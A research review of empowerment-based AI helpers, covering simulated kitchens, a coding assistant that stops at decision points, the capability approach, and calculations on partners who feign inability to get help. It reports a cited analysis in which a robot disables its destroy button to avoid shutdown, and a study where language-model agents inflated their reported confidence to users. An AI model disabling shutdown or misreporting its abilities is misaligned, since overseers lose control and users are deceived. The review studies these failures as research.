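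Another task had no map. Each turn, a helper received one unit of each of three resources and shared them between two consumers, each of whom used only two of the three kinds. When the helper shared at random, 33.6% of attempts to consume a resource failed. The failure rate fell to between 7.1% and 8.2% with helpers that maximised choice, and to 8.1% with a helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences.

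These are good results, but the tasks suited the method. In the foraging game, the partner's estimated choice averaged 55.3% of its maximum and its reward 94.3% with a cooperative companion, compared with 19.1% and 4.0% with a random one. Choice and reward rose together because a partner without help has to stand by an apple and wait. The dead-end grid was the only task where the goal lay somewhere with few options, and there the helper could do harm. The helper also had an advantage in foraging and tag, where it read the partner's action probabilities directly from the partner's program.

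### A simulated kitchen

Du and colleagues' method did not keep its perfect score in the grid when more blocks were added. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues repeated the test with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two, their ESR method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended at a similar level. On the harder versions, ESR earned much more reward, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

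Myers and colleagues then used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A program that had learned to imitate recorded play played the human's part, so no real person received help. The table gives the rewards, with the margins they report.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
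| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

The random helper is the most informative comparison. Its high scores in two of the kitchens suggest that the simulated person did much of the cooking alone. ESR outscored the random helper by 21% in the first layout, 40% in the second and 32% in the third. These gains are smaller than ESR's gains over Du and colleagues' method, which scored below the random helper in every layout and appears to have badly hindered the person in the cramped room.

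Reward inference, which tries to work out the partner's reward from its behaviour, also scored well below random in the cramped room and about the same as random in the other two layouts. Trying and failing to infer what someone wants can evidently be worse than not trying. But these results come from one implementation with one kind of simulated partner, and Myers and colleagues point out that real people may behave differently.

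### Stopping where the programmer has to decide

The most practical test so far is in programming. Coding assistants that suggest the next piece of text often begin well but then write something the programmer did not intend, so a programmer who accepts a long block spends time repairing one wrong assumption in it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose a method, Empower, that teaches an assistant to complete the predictable text and stop at the next decision.

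To build the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the following words and symbols are, given only the code up to the cut. The researchers keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop. Suppose the next five pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The running product is 0.82 after the fourth piece and 0.41 after the fifth. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer.

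The link with effective empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries about the future program can't be greater than the uncertainty about that piece:

I(next text; later program) ≤ H(next text).

When the next lines of code are obvious, typing them gives the programmer almost no influence over the program. The assistant may as well write them so the programmer can work on something that matters.

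The inequality shows only that predictable text has little influence; unpredictable text may have little too. A programmer could call a counter `i`, `k` or `idx`, and the choice would be hard for the assistant to predict even though nothing depends on it. So Empower will sometimes stop for decisions the programmer would happily have left to it.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competition problems, with a language model in the programmer's role. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code of its own. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained on continuations chosen regardless of how predictable they were. Acceptance rates alone can be misleading. With two of the three assistant models, the simulated programmer accepted suggestions from an untrained version limited to very short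 suggestions about as often as it accepted Empower's, but fewer of the resulting programs worked.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (short chunks of text) per suggestion.

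| Measure | Empower | Untrained, limited to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions shown per person, approximately | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

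The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. The acceptance percentages don't show how much text people accepted, but the last two rows help estimate it. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and about 21 with its rival. The rival's suggestions were also longer, so it probably contributed around twice as much accepted text, yet people preferred Empower.

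This fits the theory, but it isn't evidence that the participants programmed better. Ellis and colleagues report results on their preferences and the suggestions, but not how many people solved their problem with each assistant. Everyone had also spent 25 minutes on the problem before seeing an assistant, which may have made them less willing to accept long suggestions. Competition problems are short puzzles with a clear test of success. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real code can vary a lot in style and difficulty, and that the model used to estimate predictability may need to be more robust.

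The threshold was also much looser in the human study than in the simulation. Ellis and colleagues chose it after pilot participants tended to prefer it. The assistant could continue until the total probability fell to about 6%, compared with about 80% in the simulated tests. With the stricter setting, it would have stopped much sooner, and the study does not show whether people would have liked that.

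*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives another reason not to treat preference as proof of help. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from a language model, sampled 32 replies, and scored them with a preference model, a program trained to predict which reply people would rate higher. The preference model sometimes gave a reply with the potential to disempower the user a higher score than an available reply without that potential. The researchers suggest that people's short-term preferences may lean the same way. In the programming study, preference happened to favour the more restrained assistant, but it can't be relied on to do so.

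An assistant can also respond to a decision point by asking the programmer. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that asks for design decisions, stores the answers in a structured list and generates code from that list. Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid questions because questions interrupt people. But for a programmer who wants a complete program, a few interruptions may be better than an assistant that keeps stopping, and the answers tell the agent what the programmer wants.

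### Options that the partner would rather use up

In most of these experiments, gaining options also moved the partner toward their goal. The hovering copilot and the blocked passage show what happens when it doesn't. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example, a family deciding to have a child. Parents have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want a helper that tried to stop people from having children.

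Suppose a couple could go to any of 16 places without a child and only 4 with one. On this narrow measure, having a child loses them 2 of their 4 bits. Before they decide, having a child is itself an option, so an empowerment-maximising helper might take care to protect it. Once they act on a decision to have one, the helper has a reason to delay them, perhaps by repeatedly telling them that the clinic has no free appointments for a month. This is the hovering problem again, because people value options partly for the chance to use them, and a measure of how many remain falls when they do.

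Having a child also opens up possibilities, and a broader measure might count enough of these to reverse the sign. But whether the helper obstructs the couple would then depend on how someone had counted options like school plays against options like beach resorts, regardless of the couple's own view.

Some options are worth little to the person, such as a thousand places to put a cup that are all within one millimetre of each other. Similarly, a helper could offer 64 pens to someone who has to sign a form. This adds 6 bits of empowerment if the measure treats each pen as a different outcome, but the person would rather have the form explained.

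Increasing a partner's options may not be the best way to help one who just wants a task finished. In the simulated kitchen, the ESR helper learned to wait until the person had put an onion into an empty pot and then add one of its own, even though another pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that the helper was following the person's lead to increase the effect of the person's actions. This is considerate, but filling the other pot would presumably have produced soup sooner, and a partner who wanted to finish quickly might have preferred that.

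These methods have particular trouble with tasks that end when they succeed, and most tasks people ask for help with do end. Once the person has arrived, landed or submitted the program, their actions no longer affect the task, so the helper has no options left to increase. This problem doesn't show up in games that keep producing new orders or new apples, because finishing one thing leads straight to the next.

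### The capability approach

In an older debate about what it means to give people more options, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that a person's advantage lies in what they can actually do and be, which they call capabilities. A two-storey house provides safe shelter to someone who can climb the stairs, but much less to someone who can't. A library gives people the capability to read only if they can get to it and know how to read.

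In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn this approach into a formal account of when an AI system really assists someone. They start with all the combinations of activities and states that a person could achieve given their resources, characteristics and society. They argue that everyone is entitled to at least one combination that keeps them above a minimum in each of several basic areas, such as bodily health, practical reason and relationships. They consider an interaction that leaves someone with no such combination a serious wrong.

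Above those minimums, the standard is the person's own considered plan for their life. London and Heidari represent how well a life goes with separate scores, such as one for career and one for family, and they don't add the scores together. One life is better than another if it does at least as well on every score and better on some. If each life does better on a different score, neither ranks above the other, and the person has to choose.

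London and Heidari do not discuss measures in bits, but such measures can conflict with the capability approach. Suppose a person can either go out or stay in, and can separately choose among 1,024 television channels. These choices amount to 1 bit plus 10 bits. If a helper removes the wheelchair ramp and pays for a package of 4,096 channels, the total rises from 11 bits to 12. On the capability approach, this is a serious harm, because the person may have fallen below the minimum for relationships and for control over their surroundings, and extra channels cannot make up for that.

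The approach also allows help that reduces options. London and Heidari say that it need not be wrong to shrink the set of good lives open to someone, so long as that person stays above the minimums and gains something in return. The couple who have a child fit this description, as does a pilot who lands. But they also argue that helping someone reach a goal is not enough for meaningful benefit, because the goal may be trivial.

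Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reply that this account requires a helper to have a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and that fundamental capabilities are difficult to list. They also draw on Sen, but they want a measure that a robot can calculate mainly from the structure of its world: which states exist, what people can do and what tends to follow. Their objection to the capability approach as an engineering specification is fair, and London and Heidari say that they don't intend their model for automation.

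But some of the difficulty returns in Heitzig and Potham's own list of possible goals, because their formula gives every goal the same weight. The 4,096 television channels will again outweigh the ramp if each has its own entry, but not if the list has a single entry for "watching something". Somebody has to decide how finely to divide each part of life. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. That might give sensible divisions, but it would also rely on the kind of understanding they hoped to avoid.

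### Can a better measure fix this?

The easiest change is to look further ahead. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, a longer horizon turned a helper that blocked the passage into one that stayed clear of it. The same change made Du and colleagues' method worse, so a longer horizon helps only if the estimate is good enough that far ahead. It also can't help with choices that close off options permanently, such as landing the craft, which ends the flight however far ahead the copilot looks.

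Another possibility is to count the goals a person can achieve, as ICCEA power does, instead of the places they might end up. A helper that never lets the pilot land then scores lower, because the chance of achieving the goal "on the landing pad" drops to zero. Heitzig and Potham make a similar argument about orders that can't be undone. Their helper has a reason to delay, since the person keeps the power to choose while the choice is open, but in their example it eventually obeys because the person could not otherwise reach the goal.

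It doesn't always give way, however. Heitzig and Potham also analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and they include "the robot is destroyed" among the person's possible goals. For most parameter settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. Pausing the robot interrupts its help only for a while, but destroying it would end that help permanently, and this loss outweighs the one goal the robot has blocked. A couple's wish for a child has the same structure, because having the child would achieve one goal but lastingly remove other options. Counting achievable goals therefore reduces the conflict between keeping options and committing to one, but doesn't remove it.

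The exponent ζ in Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably, which can make help less scattered. Suppose a person who tries to reach the kitchen succeeds half the time, and likewise for the garden. With ζ = 2, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the helper raises the chance for the kitchen to 90% and lets the garden fall to 10%, the sum rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A helper that maximises this sum will sometimes help fully with one goal rather than partly with two.

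The formula doesn't account for which job the person wants done. It would give the same score if the garden had 90% and the kitchen 10%, but a person who wanted to sit in the garden would be much worse off with the reliable route to the kitchen. Reliability weighting gives the helper a reason to commit to one job, but the helper still needs to find out which one the person wants.

That information could come from an instruction, because Heitzig and Potham's helper has a reason to commit to obeying orders. A partner who wants the soup finished could then say so. The helper would be much more useful to people who want results, but it would also do jobs on request that they could do themselves. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the designer could discourage dependence by making the helper assume a small chance that it will later start to act at random. Help that leaves the person able to cope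 alone would then score higher.

An empowerment-based helper could also infer the person's goal. Du and colleagues suggest this hybrid after noticing that their two helpers failed in complementary ways. When the goal-inference helper had put a block on the goal and the person stood waiting beside it, switching to empowerment would have moved the block away. They did not test a hybrid, but it might come close to the 2.57 steps of goal inference when its guess about the goal is right and still help the person when the guess is wrong.

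Heitzig and Potham describe a smoother combination. In place of a plain sum over possible goals, the helper would weight each goal by its current probability and update the probabilities as it watches:

*W* = log₂ Σ P(*g*) × *V*(*g*)^ζ.

Suppose the helper can either keep four rooms open, each of which the person reaches 90% of the time, or guarantee that the person can reach the kitchen and close the rest. With ζ = 2, the first plan gives a sum of 0.81 whatever the person wants. The second gives a sum equal to the probability that they want the kitchen. The helper therefore closes the other rooms only once it is more than 81% sure that the person wants the kitchen.

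How fast those probabilities should change is a separate choice. A helper that barely changes them is nearly goal-agnostic, while one that changes them quickly behaves like an ordinary goal-inference assistant. People tend to keep a goal for a while, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) models this by dividing time into windows in which the person's goal is fixed but hidden from the robot. During a window, keeping the other rooms open benefits the person only by guarding against the helper's mistakes. Once the window ends, a helper that has closed those rooms has to reopen them, if it can.

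A designer could also rely less on the measure. Heitzig and Potham have their helper favour actions that increase power without always choosing the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss part of what power means to people. They also mention using it as a constraint, so that the helper pursues some other objective but never lets the person's power fall below its starting level. This constraint would probably have allowed the copilot to help with steering, but taken literally it would still have ruled out the landing.

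## Does a false claim of inability still pay?

A partner can still gain by lying about its abilities when the helper maximises empowerment. But the lie changes which job the helper thinks will open the most options, so the partner may lose help it needed. Whether the partner gains overall depends on how much effort the lie saves, what else the helper could be doing, and how readily the helper believes the partner's claims. The example below quantifies these effects. The calculations are original, because none of the studies described so far includes a partner who lies about what it can do.

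### A door and a crate

Suppose a building has ten rooms. Four are open, four are behind a heavy door that an able partner can open with effort *e*, and two are behind a crate that only the helper can move. The helper has time to hold the door or move the crate, but not both. It believes what its partner says about doors and chooses the act that adds more empowerment.

If the partner truthfully says it can open the door, the helper counts eight reachable rooms. Holding the door would add nothing, while moving the crate would add log₂(10/8) = 0.32 bits, so the helper moves the crate. If the partner falsely says it can't open the door, the helper counts only four reachable rooms. Holding the door would then add 1 bit by raising the count to eight, while moving the crate would add 0.58 bits by raising it to six. The helper therefore holds the door, and the two rooms behind the crate stay blocked.

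To see whether this is a good trade for the partner, suppose that it is equally likely to want any of the ten rooms, that reaching the right one is worth *v*, and that it has to speak before it knows which one it will want. An honest partner can reach every room but has to open the door four times in ten. A lying partner never opens the door but can reach only eight rooms:

honest: *v* − 0.4*e*
lying: 0.8*v*

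The gain from feigning is therefore 0.4*e* − 0.2*v*, which is positive only if *e* is more than half of *v*. If a room is worth 10 and opening the door takes 4 units of effort, the partner gets 8.4 by being honest and 8 by lying. If opening it takes 6 units, the partner gets 7.6 by being honest and 8 by lying. Lying gains the partner at most 2 here, because a partner that needed more than 10 units of effort to open the door would leave it shut anyway.

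The fraction is a half because there are half as many rooms behind the crate as behind the door. With three rooms behind the crate, the effort would have to exceed three-quarters of *v*. With five rooms, the helper would move the crate whatever the partner said. So a partner gains nothing by falsely claiming to be unable to open a door if the helper can make more rooms accessible by clearing another obstacle.

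Without the crate, any effort at all would be a reason to lie. The partner risks losing something only because the helper had a better way to help it. A flatmate with a free afternoon and nothing else to do is in a weak position. (Another person who needs help could also give the helper something better to do, but then that person bears the cost of the lie.)

### When lying always pays

If the helper has time for both acts, it moves the crate for an honest partner, who still opens the door itself, but does both jobs for a liar. The liar gains 0.4*e*, however small *e* is.

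The same happens if the helper acts only when the gain in empowerment is large enough. Many helpers will have such a threshold even if nobody sets one on purpose. The coefficient in Du and colleagues' reward implies one whenever helping also lowers the reward. If moving anything lowers the reward by 0.05 because it drains the battery, and each bit of empowerment raises it by 0.1, the helper acts only for gains above 0.5 bits. It therefore holds the door for the liar but doesn't help the honest partner, to whom the crate is worth only 0.32 bits.

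Any threshold between 0.32 bits and 1 bit has this effect. A lower threshold changes nothing, and a higher one makes the helper also ignore people who really can't open the door. Extra options add fewer bits for someone who already has many, so a threshold meant to prevent excessive help withdraws help from honest, able partners first.

A partner that already knows which room it wants can lie selectively. It claims to be weak when the room is behind the door, which saves *e*, and tells the truth when the room is behind the crate. On average, this also gains 0.4*e* over always telling the truth. The helper still doesn't estimate the partner's goal, but the claim now works as a request for a particular door.

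The helper could prevent this by asking about doors once and holding the partner to its answer, since most people's strength doesn't change from one room to the next. The partner would then have to give one answer for many visits, and over any single visit lying would again benefit the partner only if *e* exceeded half of *v*.

Repeated visits bring a different problem, however. Suppose the crate stays where the helper puts it, but the door swings shut and needs holding every time. A helper that adds up the partner's bits over three or more visits does best to move the crate on the first visit and hold the door on all the others. The liar does badly on the first visit, when it can reach only six rooms without giving itself away. From the second visit on, it can use all ten rooms and never opens the door. Over *T* visits it gains

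0.4 × (*Te* − *v*),

so lying pays once *T* is greater than *v*/*e*. If opening the door costs a tenth of what a room is worth, that happens after ten visits. A helper that looked only one visit ahead would hold the door each time and never get round to the crate, so a lie about such an easy door would never pay. Looking further ahead makes the helper more useful to people who really are weak, but also easier to exploit. One-off jobs run out, and then nothing competes with a recurring chore like the laundry.

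### When the helper doesn't rely on the claim

A false claim makes no difference if the helper cannot take it into account. Du and colleagues' grid-world helper uses a fixed list of moves, which nothing the person says can change. Similarly, a helper that assumed everyone could open doors would move the crate whether its partner was honest or lying. A lying partner would then have to open the door itself or give up on four rooms.

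But the helper's assumption may be wrong. Someone who really couldn't open the door would get six rooms from this helper instead of eight, and would have no way to correct the assumption. The best helper would know exactly what each partner could do, but in most settings a helper doesn't have that information.

A helper can also waste effort without being lied to, if it wrongly assumes that a person is unable to do something. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door kept the person from reaching the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation was built so that the person could not open the door. A robot that planned on the same assumption would do the whole job even for someone who could easily have used the key.

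The coding assistant built by Ellis and colleagues, which stops when the next text is hard to predict, doesn't take the programmer's ability as an input either. A programmer who adds the comment "I don't understand loops" should get longer suggestions only if the comment makes the next lines easier to predict. An honest instruction describing what the loop should do would probably work much better.

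Most helpers will be unsure about their partner. If *q* is the probability that the partner can't open the door, holding it adds *q* bits on average. Moving the crate adds

0.58*q* + 0.32 × (1 − *q*)

bits on average. The door comes out ahead if *q* is above about 0.44. A claim therefore matters only if it lifts the helper's estimate from below 0.44 to above it. If the helper averaged the number of rooms instead of bits, the threshold would be 0.5. The logarithm makes the helper slightly easier to persuade.

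The more partners lie, the less a claim changes the helper's estimate. Suppose 10 partners in every 100 really can't open the door, and all 10 say so. If 12 of the other 90 falsely claim the same, the claim is true in 10 of 22 cases (45%), and the helper still acts on it. With 13 liars, it is true in 43% of cases, and the helper moves the crate for everyone. The liars then stop gaining, but the 10 partners who needed the door each lose access to two rooms.

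A partner doesn't have to claim that it can never open the door. Under ICCEA power, with the reliability exponent ζ at 2, a room that the partner reaches with probability *p* counts as *p*² of a room. If the partner can open the door a fraction *p* of the time, the total is 4 + 4*p*² before any help, 8 if the helper holds the door, and 6 + 4*p*² if the helper moves the crate. The helper holds the door if *p* is below 0.71, so the partner needs to claim only that it fails about three times in ten. This claim is much harder to disprove, because the helper could watch the partner open the door several times and still believe it.

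A partner can also get help by falsely claiming to be slow. In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham discount a goal according to how long the person takes to reach it. With a discount of 1% per step, the helper in the example would hold the door for a partner who said opening it took 35 steps or more. The discount also benefits honest partners, since someone who can open the door only with a long struggle gets it held without having to exaggerate.

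### Compared with serving whoever says they can't

The obvious alternative is a helper that does whatever its partner claims to be unable to do. The table compares the two helpers when a room is worth 10 and opening the door carries a penalty of 4. The last column shows what a partner who truly can't open the door would get. Each helper has time for one act unless otherwise noted.

| Helper | Honest, able partner | Lying, able partner | Payoff from feigning | Truly unable partner |
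|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises empowerment, believes claims | 8.4 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.0 |
| The same, with time for both acts | 8.4 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| The same, acting only for gains above 0.5 bits | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Maximises empowerment, assumes everyone can open doors | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Maximises empowerment, knows what each partner can do | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Serves claimed need; honest partner asks for nothing | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
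| Serves claimed need; honest partner asks for the crate to be moved | 8.4 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.0 |

The last two rows show that the empowerment-based helper's advantage comes from looking for useful work without being asked, rather than from being better at spotting lies. An able partner can truthfully say that it can't move the crate. If it says so, the helper that serves claimed need gives it the same help as the empowerment-based helper would, and lying about the door is just as unattractive. But the partner may not know that there are rooms behind the crate, or may not like to ask. In that case, only the empowerment-based helper would help with the crate, so an honest partner has more to lose by lying to it.

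Empowerment-based assistance also doesn't limit how big a lie can be. A partner that claims it can't walk at all seems able to reach only the room it is in. Pushing it round the building in a wheelchair and holding the door would let it reach eight rooms, a gain of 3 bits of empowerment. The helper's preference for letting people act for themselves offers little protection here, because the claim rules out the ways the partner could do so.

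Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) provide some evidence of how readily a partner will leave work to a helper that serves its goals. In *Training an Interactive Helper*, they trained a partner and a helper together on a row of five squares. Objects of two kinds appeared at the ends of the row, and only the partner knew which kind was good. Each good object that either agent collected earned a shared reward of 1, and each bad one brought a shared penalty of 1. Every move by the partner carried a penalty of 0.1, while the helper's moves carried none. The helper had to work out from the partner's behaviour which objects to collect.

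A partner trained alone made 29.48 moves per episode and earned a reward of 5.99 out of a possible 10. With the helper, it made 3.98 moves and earned 9.29. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the partner making fewer moves. Once the helper had learned which objects were good, the partner hardly moved. Even when a good object was right next to the partner, it waited for the helper to cross the row and collect the object.

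Woodward and colleagues penalized the partner's moves to make delegation easy to see. The partner didn't pretend to be unable to move, and leaving the work to the helper was efficient because the two shared the reward and using the helper's time didn't reduce it. Still, the partner learned to give up work it could easily do to save a tenth of an object's value. In the door-and-crate example, a saving that small would not justify lying about the door on a single visit, because that helper, unlike the one in the foraging game, had something else to do.

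### Pretending to have poor judgement

A partner can also pretend to be bad at making choices. This makes no difference to ordinary empowerment, and under ICCEA power it usually backfires, because the helper offers fewer options to a partner who seems likely to waste them.

A partner whose rationality parameter β is 2 might behave as if it were 1. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula would then cut the partner's ideal menu from about six options to two. If the menu includes the option the partner wants, the partner picks it 60% of the time from six options and 88% of the time from two. But the shorter menu is only a third as likely to include it. With ten equally likely goals, pretending therefore lowers the partner's chance of getting what it wants from 36% to 18%.

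A false claim of inability could still help a partner who was sure that its favourite goal would stay on the helper's list, since its chance of getting that goal would rise from 60% to 88%. This seems most likely for common requests, if the helper keeps those when it shortens the list. But the formula gives all goals equal weight, so it doesn't guarantee that common ones will stay.

A person who seems even more confused loses the choice altogether. Offering two options gives a person who picks correctly with probability *p* a power of log₂(2*p*²) bits, which falls below zero once *p* is under 0.71 (a β of about 0.88). If the helper picks one job and does it, the person has exactly zero bits, which is now better. Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about labelled buttons. Their robot commits itself to the buttons only if it estimates that the person is rational enough to use them.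 Someone who feigned confusion to avoid deciding would succeed, but would also have no say in what the robot did.

A false claim of inability may have other drawbacks. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold things a person could use to harm themselves unless it judges the person sufficiently rational. They also point out that if β depends on the situation, the robot has a reason to favour situations in which β is higher, and they suspect that it would teach people useful skills. The pretender might therefore have to spend time being taught things it already knows.

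Extra requests for confirmation would be a much smaller nuisance. With two options and a discount of 1% per step, the formula in the later paper gives one confirmation at β = 2, so the person chooses twice, and two confirmations at β = 1. For a partner whose β is really 2, the second confirmation lowers the discounted chance of getting what it wants only from 95.7% to 95.5%. The robot asks again only when it expects the delay to do the person little harm.

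The robot also stops asking for confirmation if the partner feigns too much confusion. Heitzig and Potham found that the ideal number of confirmations can rise with the error rate and then fall, because a very confused person is likely to answer the confirmation wrongly too. At an error rate of 49%, the formula gives no confirmations, and the robot acts on the first order.

### The missing experiment

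No published experiment seems to have paired an empowerment-based helper with a partner that pretends to be unable to do something. Heitzig and Potham say tests with real people are crucially needed. A good first test would include a partner who lies about what they can do.

A test of feigning could reuse the simulations from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which studied effects on bystanders in 400 random grids where a helper moves boxes, with 100 grids for each of four levels of helper ability. Some boxes would have to be light enough for the partner to push, and others too heavy. The partner would also need its own reward, which the helper didn't share and which dropped whenever the partner pushed a box. Random layouts would vary how much the partner could gain from each kind of box.

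The test would need three partners: one that is able and honest, one that is able but free to lie, and one that is truly unable. Comparing the first two would show how much a partner gains by feigning incapacity. The third is needed because a helper can make lying pointless by ignoring everyone, and the test should show how much that harms people who need help. Researchers could then vary the effort saved, the time the helper has and whether the partner knows its goal before it speaks. If the door-and-crate calculation is roughly right, lying on a single visit should become worthwhile when the ratio of effort saved to the goal's value exceeds the ratio of options lost to options that no longer take effort.

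Researchers could script the partner's lie to measure how much it gains, or let the partner learn from experience to see whether it discovers the lie by itself. The foraging result suggests that a learning partner would at least discover how little work it could get away with.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) offers a possible template for studying this in language models. It told each agent its true chance of getting a task right and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who would decide whether to delegate the task. Because the agent knew the true figure, a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. Misreporting was severe and mostly in one direction. The study also asked what payoff the agent expected from each report. When the user trusted the agent, theory predicted that the agent would always inflate its confidence, but at one setting it did so at a rate of 0.716. The agents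 had underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure their reputation was.

In that experiment, an agent gained by seeming able. A test of feigned incapacity would reverse the incentive by giving help to agents that reported low ability. Asking agents what payoffs they expected would be just as useful there, because researchers could then tell whether a truthful agent was reluctant to lie or had failed to notice that lying would benefit it.

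Programming would be a more realistic setting, and Ellis and colleagues already have a measure that charges the programmer for effort. Their discounted pass rate gives a failed program zero and a correct one

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A programmer who writes 200 tokens of a correct program without help scores 0.905, while one who only reads those tokens after an assistant writes them scores 0.980. A programmer who could get the assistant to write the code by feigning incompetence would therefore gain only if doing so lowered the chance of a correct program by less than about 8%. Real programmers may dislike writing code more than these weights imply, so an experiment with people should measure how much they would give up to avoid it.

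## Can a partner steer the helper by changing how it behaves?

A partner can mislead a helper that learns by watching, even without claiming anything. A helper that uses effective empowerment or one of the choice measures infers the partner's options from the partner's actions, so the partner can change the result by acting differently. The first effects described in this section follow from the formulas, but nobody seems to have tested them with a partner that deliberately behaves this way.

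### Doing nothing

Suppose a person has two buttons, one for the kettle and one for the radio, and each works reliably. Looking one step ahead, effective empowerment is the entropy of the person's presses. It is 1 bit for someone who uses both buttons equally, 0.47 bits for someone who presses the kettle button 90% of the time, and zero for someone who always presses it. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in all three cases.

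Now suppose both buttons are jammed and the helper can free them. The helper's reward for freeing them is 1 bit if the person uses both equally and 0.47 bits if the split is 90 to 10. If the person always does the same thing, the helper gets no reward for freeing the buttons or for anything else it might do. A partner that sits still and waits to be served therefore leaves the helper with no incentive to act. The learning algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also gives some weight to varied behaviour, so a helper with a motionless partner would probably drift towards acting at random.

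So passivity is a poor way to get help from this kind of helper. But an honest person who has given up on the jammed buttons looks the same to the helper as someone who is faking. The helper has no reason to free the buttons until the person tries them again, which the person has no reason to do until they work. Someone who keeps pressing does better, because the presses have an effect as soon as the helper happens to free the buttons, and the helper can learn from that.

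Pretending to be clumsy can raise a person's effective empowerment. If someone who always wants tea deliberately hits the radio button 30% of the time, their effective empowerment rises from 0 to 0.88 bits, because the calculation uses the button they pressed and what happened next, not the button they meant to press. Clumsiness lowers the measure only if it comes between the recorded action and the result, for instance if the helper records "lifts the cup" and the person sometimes drops it. Even then, a low score attracts help only if the helper can raise it.

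### Training the helper

A partner can exploit this measure by being active only in situations it likes. The helper that Myers and colleagues trained earns more reward when its partner's actions affect what happens next, so the partner can influence when the helper is rewarded by choosing when to vary its actions.

Suppose the first flatmate has such a helper, which needs five steps to do his washing and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. If he is honest, he uses his two buttons equally whether or not the washing is done. The helper gets a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits either way, so it has no reason to do the washing. If he is scheming, he lies on the sofa until the washing is done, then uses both buttons equally. Leaving the washing now gives the helper nothing, while doing it gives 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 bits. The helper learns to do the washing, although nobody has mentioned it or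 pretended to be unable to do it.

He could also steer the helper without lying still, by pressing the kettle button 90% of the time until the washing is done and 50% of the time afterwards. The helper would then earn 4.7 bits for leaving the washing and 7.8 for doing it.

The scheme is slow, because the helper has to do the washing by chance before it can learn that doing so is rewarded. The flatmate could speed this up the way people train dogs, by becoming active at first when the helper approaches the basket, and later only when it picks the basket up. He would also have to stay more active when the helper does the washing than when it doesn't, or the helper would gradually unlearn the behaviour as it kept learning.

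Calculated laziness wins the flatmate help, but ordinary laziness can teach the helper to leave the work to him. Many people are busy while there is work to do and rest once it is finished. If the flatmate uses both buttons until the washing is done and then lies down, the helper gets 10 bits for leaving the washing and 4.1 bits for doing it, so it learns to leave it.

The theorem that links effective empowerment to the partner's reward doesn't rule out this exploit, because it assumes that the partner tends to choose the best actions given the helper's current behaviour. The scheming flatmate instead chooses actions to influence what the helper learns. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by freezing the partner's behaviour before they trained the helper, which a designer can't do with a person.

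### Dithering, and writing predictable code

Immediate choice is even easier to inflate, because it is the entropy of the partner's next action. Someone who reaches a fork and goes left 95% of the time has an immediate choice of 0.29 bits. If they dither and are equally likely to go either way, they have 1 bit. A partner that dithers near the sofa and walks purposefully everywhere else gives the helper a reason to keep it near the sofa.

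A longer horizon makes dithering less effective. Someone who paces between two squares never has more than 1 bit of entropic choice, however far ahead the helper looks, while someone who is equally likely to end up on any of 16 squares has 4 bits. But a long horizon is often impractical in larger environments. If the helper has to predict the partner's actions with a neural network, a partner that follows a pattern too complicated for the network to learn will also appear undecided, even though it is doing exactly what it planned.

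A partner gets more help from the coding assistant Empower by being predictable. At the 80% threshold that Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, Empower should write 22 pieces of text in a row if each has a probability of 99%, but only four at 95% and two at 90%. It will therefore write more of the code for a programmer who sticks to conventional code.

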